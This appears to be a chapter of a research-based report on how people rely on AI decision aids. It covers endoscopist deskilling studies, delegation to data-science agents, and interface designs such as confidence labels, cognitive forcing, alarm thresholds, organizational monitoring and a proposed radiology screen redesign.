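In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Whether an examination used the AI depended on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

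The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the study did not report how long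 endoscopists spent looking for polyps, which can strongly affect how many they find.

The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with endoscopists whose unaided performance had already declined. But both rates would also fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the endoscopists had lost no skill. The figures are consistent with this explanation. If AI raises detection by a fifth, as an earlier trial of this device found, a rate of 25.3% with AI corresponds to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% observed.

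Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and focused when working without AI. That would be a change in behaviour, and it might disappear if the AI were removed.

### A trial that took the AI away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI is removed. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

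| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, during the period of use | Without AI, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after its removal than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in the Polish study may have been a temporary effect of working with AI on other days. The two studies, which share an author, Yuichi Mori, can therefore both be right.

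The Norwegian trial does not rule out lasting harm. For the experienced group, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the six endoscopists in this group improved and three got worse. For the inexperienced group, more than a year of extra experience could have hidden a loss of skill, and some endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved faster, while the others did not change significantly. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over three years. A better test would introduce AI at randomly chosen times in different hospitals, then measure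 unaided performance while AI is in use and after it is removed.

### Expertise and delegation to agents

People with little skill at a task tend to follow AI more. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutors' responses with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Novices followed it more, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its mistakes. In most conditions, people with the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone. By contrast, the experienced trivia players studied by Gor and colleagues failed to benefit from good AI advice (3.9% of opportunities) more often than they were misled by bad advice (1.7%).

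Novices who use an agent that does the whole task can produce finished work that they do not understand. Ma and colleagues divided the 20 professionals in their study into eight experts and 12 novices by self-rated data-science experience. The novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts'. But on questions about the models they had just built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%.

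One designer pasted the task into the agent, then sent only one more prompt, asking whether the result met the requirements. His notebook was complete, but he could not explain any of it. Three of the eight experts also scored zero for understanding, including one who had given the work to several agents and run out of time to review it.

Expertise gave little protection against the flaw described earlier, in which the agent used a circular stand-in for who had left the company. Of the 15 participants whose notebooks included a model, seven of nine novices and four of six experts had models with this flaw, and none of those 11 noticed it. Because the agent made this mistake by default, a warning about it might have helped more than general data science experience, though Ma and colleagues did not test this.

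Novices were also poor at predicting how much they would delegate. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had predicted, and none were more involved. Experts erred in both directions. But the question was about participants' usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain some of the gap.

Participants who stayed more involved understood more of the result (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of the task (−0.59). Someone who always delegates may therefore finish more work without learning how to check it, like the later operators Bainbridge described, who never ran the plant themselves. But staying involved does not build skill quickly. Another novice designer spent the half hour asking the agent questions, built nothing, and could not recall the details afterwards.

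## Designing the interface

A designer can choose what a novice sees, when it appears and what she has to do before she continues, but cannot give her years of practice. Each design choice helps prevent a particular failure, and nearly all of them slow the user down.

### What to show, and where

Operators can miss information on one screen while looking at another, so it helps to put information on the displays they already use for their work. In the nuclear simulator, transparency helped when the information appeared beside the equipment on the crews' normal displays but not when an agent had its own screens, although the two setups also differed in other ways. Adding information can clutter the main display, so it should show only what could change the operator's next action.

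An interface can put other information behind a click, but many people will never click. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. The AI showed its analysis and a table comparing it with the physician's, and physicians could then ask it questions. Of the 43 who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, 14 never asked it a question, yet all 14 changed an answer after reading its analysis. The interface should therefore show anything that needs a response without waiting for the user to ask. Long explanations can stay on demand because they make every check take longer.

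The comparison table is worth copying because it made disagreements easy to find. It listed each possible diagnosis, whether the physician or the AI had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone and 82% or 85% with the system, depending on whether they or the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87%. An earlier trial with the same cases and an unmodified language model found no significant benefit. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their design, which is plausible, but the two trials had different participants and graders.

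### How to show uncertainty

A confidence label is meant to stop people from accepting a wrong answer just because it looks authoritative. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled with the system's confidence, which was high, moderate or slight. When the label matched the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

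The experiment shows what a nearly perfect label could achieve. The researchers counted a label as well calibrated if the AI was right and highly confident, or wrong and only slightly confident. Designers cannot label advice that way because they would need to know the answers in advance.

Before adding a confidence label to an AI's advice, a designer should check how often past advice was right at each confidence level. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time when its confidence is low, and the user alone would be right 55% of the time on those cases. A user who rejects advice because it is labelled low-confidence will make more mistakes than one who follows it. The label helps only if the AI's low-confidence advice is worse than the user's own judgement, or if the label prompts her to look for more evidence.

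The wording an AI uses to express uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. In their own study, a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People accepted about 77% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones with the bar, compared with 83% and 52% without it, though chance could explain these differences.

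### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice, to counter the habit of agreeing without checking it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test, with 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time.

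Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- they had to click a button to see the suggestion
- they had to answer first, and could then change their answer
- they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion

The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

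| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people chose its ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it. But people with forcing still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because they also rejected more good suggestions (last row), so *f* rose along with *c*.

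On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a small difference that could be chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex. Dislike of forcing was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, but these people also benefited more. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between them and others. Their data support this for the complete task, but both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the right ingredient.

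### Later tests of answering first

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of answering first in particular. Later tests of that step have mostly had disappointing results.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the last of three cases, an AI gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But once the first group saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or change it, only 43% were right, which was not significantly more than the other group's 34% at the same step. Few people adopted the AI's verdict outright, and most of those who were wrong chose a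 "medium" probability of guilt.

Thinking first also lowered accuracy when the AI was right. In the two such cases, 63% of people who saw the AI's verdict before judging got both right, compared with 35% of those who judged alone.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that answering before seeing the AI's answer increased overreliance. Their 300 participants predicted which university students would drop out, with an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Schlicker and colleagues found no overall benefit when physicians classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer. In Everett's trial, the order made no significant difference to total scores, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants,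 in which three other forcing methods did not reduce the AI's influence.

Asking for the person's answer first is still useful if someone keeps that answer. A hospital can then compare it with the AI's independent answer and send disagreements to a second physician. This arrangement beat ordinary AI advice in all ten of Berger and colleagues' data sets. The AI must not see the person's answer either, because if it repeats that answer, its agreement gives false reassurance. In a sample from Everett's trial, the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had entered them first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

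The right order also depends on the time available. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied urgent medical decisions, and many participants decided before the AI's recommendation appeared. They chose a wrong answer before seeing it in 51 cases, and switched from a wrong answer to a right one afterwards in only 15. Designers of interfaces for emergencies should therefore worry more about showing advice too late than too early.

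### Questions, warnings and nudges

A designer can also interrupt people with a question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the plans that AI agents show before they start work. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would change if a step were different, a third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

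People asked about assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, significantly fewer than people asked what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question than for asking either one. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a designer who relied on users' preferences would have made the worse choice.

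Requiring more effort from people does not always improve how they rely on AI. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a plain disclaimer improved people's reliance on a language model more than versions that took longer to read. One version left people to work out the answer from the advice, which nearly doubled their relative reading time on estimation questions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that warnings could reduce how much of an AI's bias people adopted in a simulated diagnosis task. These results are more encouraging than those for the trust calibration feedback described earlier, which did not improve accuracy.

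Nudges are lighter still, because people can ignore them. In a randomized trial with 72 physicians, reported in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested whether a behavioural nudge could reduce the harm that flawed AI advice had done in their earlier trial. Any such trial should measure the nudge's effect on how people use good advice as well as bad. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a nudge makes people reject 20 percentage points more of its wrong answers and 3 points more of its right ones. The team gains 2 points of accuracy from rejecting wrong answers but loses 2.7 from rejecting right ones, so the nudge lowers overall accuracy, even though it would look successful in a trial that used only flawed advice.

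All these steps take time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 cases a day adds 100 minutes of work, but only 10 minutes if it applies to the riskiest tenth. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such steps selectively, though this requires predicting which cases are riskiest. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* thinks professionals may put up with the extra steps when the stakes are high, but expects most people to abandon a tool that imposes them on routine work.

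### Where to set an alarm

An alarm helps people notice faults, but a sensitive alarm produces more false alarms and a strict one misses more faults. Suppose a pump develops a fault on one day in 1,000, or about ten times in 10,000 days. A sensor gives one reading a day. The readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 on normal days and on 3 on faulty days. A false alarm takes an hour of inspection, and a missed fault does damage equivalent to 1,000 hours.

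| Alarm sounds above | False alarms | Faults missed | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,585 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 1,813 |
| 1.5 | 667 | 0.7 | 1.4% | 1,335 |
| 2.0 | 227 | 1.6 | 3.6% | 1,814 |
| 3.0 | 13 | 5.0 | 27% | 5,013 |

With *d′* as the distance between the two curves, the cheapest threshold is

*d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*

where β is the number of normal days per faulty day, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. Here β is 999/1,000, so its logarithm is almost zero and the best threshold is 1.5. If a missed fault cost ten times as much, the threshold would drop to about 0.7, and there would be more than 2,000 false alarms.

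At the threshold of 1.5, almost 99% of alarms are false, and the calculation assumes that the crew responds to every one. If the crew ignores half of the alarms, the loss rises to about 5,700 hours. If it answers fewer than about 94%, the plant would do better with a threshold of 2.0 and a crew that answers every alarm. A designer therefore has to measure how often the crew actually responds and set the threshold accordingly.

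Two levels of alarm can help. Above 3.0, about one alarm in four is real, which justifies stopping work. Between 1.5 and 3.0, only about one in 150 is real, so those readings could go on a list for the next routine inspection if the fault develops slowly enough. A better sensor would help more. If it moved the faulty readings to 4, a threshold of 2.0 would give the same 227 false alarms and miss only 0.2 faults.

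### Who starts a handover

After some alarms, the person or the system takes over a task. An operator who does not know who is in control may do nothing, or work against the system. The Army aviators described earlier seemed to understand the situation better when they decided on handovers themselves. A sensible default is for the system to offer a handover and the person to accept it. This adds a decision for someone who may already be overloaded, so the offer has to come early, and the system needs a safe course of action if nobody responds.

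### Feedback and monitoring

People can learn from feedback which advice to doubt, as the pooled experiments described earlier suggest, but real outcomes arrive late and only for some cases. A radiologist who reports a suspicious spot may get a biopsy result within weeks, but if she and the AI both miss a tumour, she may hear about it years later or never. If biopsies were her only feedback, she would learn about false alarms but almost nothing about misses. Mixing in old scans with known outcomes would let her learn about misses too, though reading them would take some time.

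Even with feedback, one person sees too few cases to notice a system getting worse. Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. A physician who learns the outcome of ten cases a week and becomes suspicious after three errors will notice in only about a third of weeks, and would have a false alarm in 7% of weeks when the error rate was still 10%. A hospital that pools 200 cases a week and investigates after 30 errors will notice in about 97% of weeks, with false alarms in under 2% of weeks at the original rate. Most physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not notice even a total failure, so monitoring is the organization's job, and it needs staff to check outcomes and someone with the authority to turn the system off.

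Organizations may also have information about reliability that their staff never see. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Only about 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk reoffend, but officials do not see this figure when they use the system, and they disagree with its classifications just 3.2% of the time. That rate covers all classifications, so it does not show how often officials accept an incorrect "high risk" classification. Displaying the 18% figure beside each "high risk" classification would take little effort.

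### A tool that doctors stopped using

A good interface can't improve performance if people don't use the tool. A British trial covering 205 general practices, with more than 1.5 million registered patients, gave some of the practices an AI stethoscope that checks for heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that practices with the device did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall.

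Doctors used the device for nearly 13,000 examinations in a year. Patients they examined with it were nearly twice as likely as other patients to get a new diagnosis of heart failure, and three times as likely to get one of an irregular heart rhythm. Some of that difference probably arose because doctors are more likely to use the device when they already suspect heart disease.

In some practices, use declined because the stethoscope added steps to each appointment and did not connect well with the patient records. Uptake limits the benefit of any tool. If a device doubled detection but doctors used it on only one in 20 of the patients who could benefit, total detection would rise by 5%. Saving the doctor a minute of typing might then help patients more than improving the algorithm's accuracy.

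### What Article 14 asks

The EU's AI Act regulates some of these choices. Article 14 also requires providers to build high-risk systems with interface tools that let people oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

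These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices.

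The article sets goals without specifying a design. A provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a line of small print saying that AI can make mistakes. The requirement for two separate confirmations is more promising than a warning to be careful, because it changes what people do.

### Redesigning a radiologist's screen

Suppose a radiologist opens a chest scan, and an AI's result, "Cancer suspected, 91%", immediately appears in a separate window. Coloured patches show which regions influenced the AI most. She can click to accept or reject the result, and a footer warns that AI can make mistakes. The following changes would address the failures described above.

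1. Put the AI's result in the image viewer she already uses, and copy confirmed findings into her report automatically. Extra steps and poor links to patient records helped to sink the stethoscope.

2. Hide the result until she has recorded her own finding, and have the AI finish its analysis without seeing hers. The evidence that answering first improves her final decision is weak. The purpose here is to get two independent readings.

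3. If the readings disagree, send the scan to a second radiologist who has seen neither. Suppose each reader and the AI are right on 90% of scans, with independent errors. The second radiologist would then read 18% of scans, and the final answer would be right 97.2% of the time. It would miss 2.8% of tumours and give 2.8% of healthy patients unnecessary tests, compared with 1% and 19% under the earlier rule of testing whenever either reading is suspicious. A hospital that considers missed tumours much worse could add extra tests for some of the disagreements.

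4. Replace the coloured patches with an outline of the suspicious spot, next to the same area on the patient's previous scan. She can then see whether the spot has grown. This follows from the argument that explanations help when people can verify them quickly, but nobody in the experiments described here tested this display on radiologists.

5. Replace "91%" with the AI's record on similar scans, for example "right on 70 of the last 100 blurred scans". Descriptions of where an AI does well and badly helped people in earlier experiments to rely on it more selectively. The hospital should leave the figure out if the record is about the same for every kind of scan, because it would not help her tell good results from bad ones.

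6. Replace the footer with a list of what the AI did not have, such as the patient's symptoms and smoking history. People with a photograph of a house improved on the estimates of an AI that lacked it, so she should know where she has an advantage.

7. Show her the outcomes of her past cases as they arrive, and mix in a few old scans with known answers, including tumours that are easy to miss. She would learn where she and the AI each go wrong.

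8. Have the hospital track the AI's errors across all its radiologists, and give it a way to withdraw the AI from every screen at once. The heart-sound experiment suggests that she would probably not notice a failing AI herself.

The changes might interfere with one another. For example, radiologists may read less carefully if they know a colleague will settle disagreements. The hospital should therefore test both screens on scans with known outcomes, and also score the AI and the radiologists separately.
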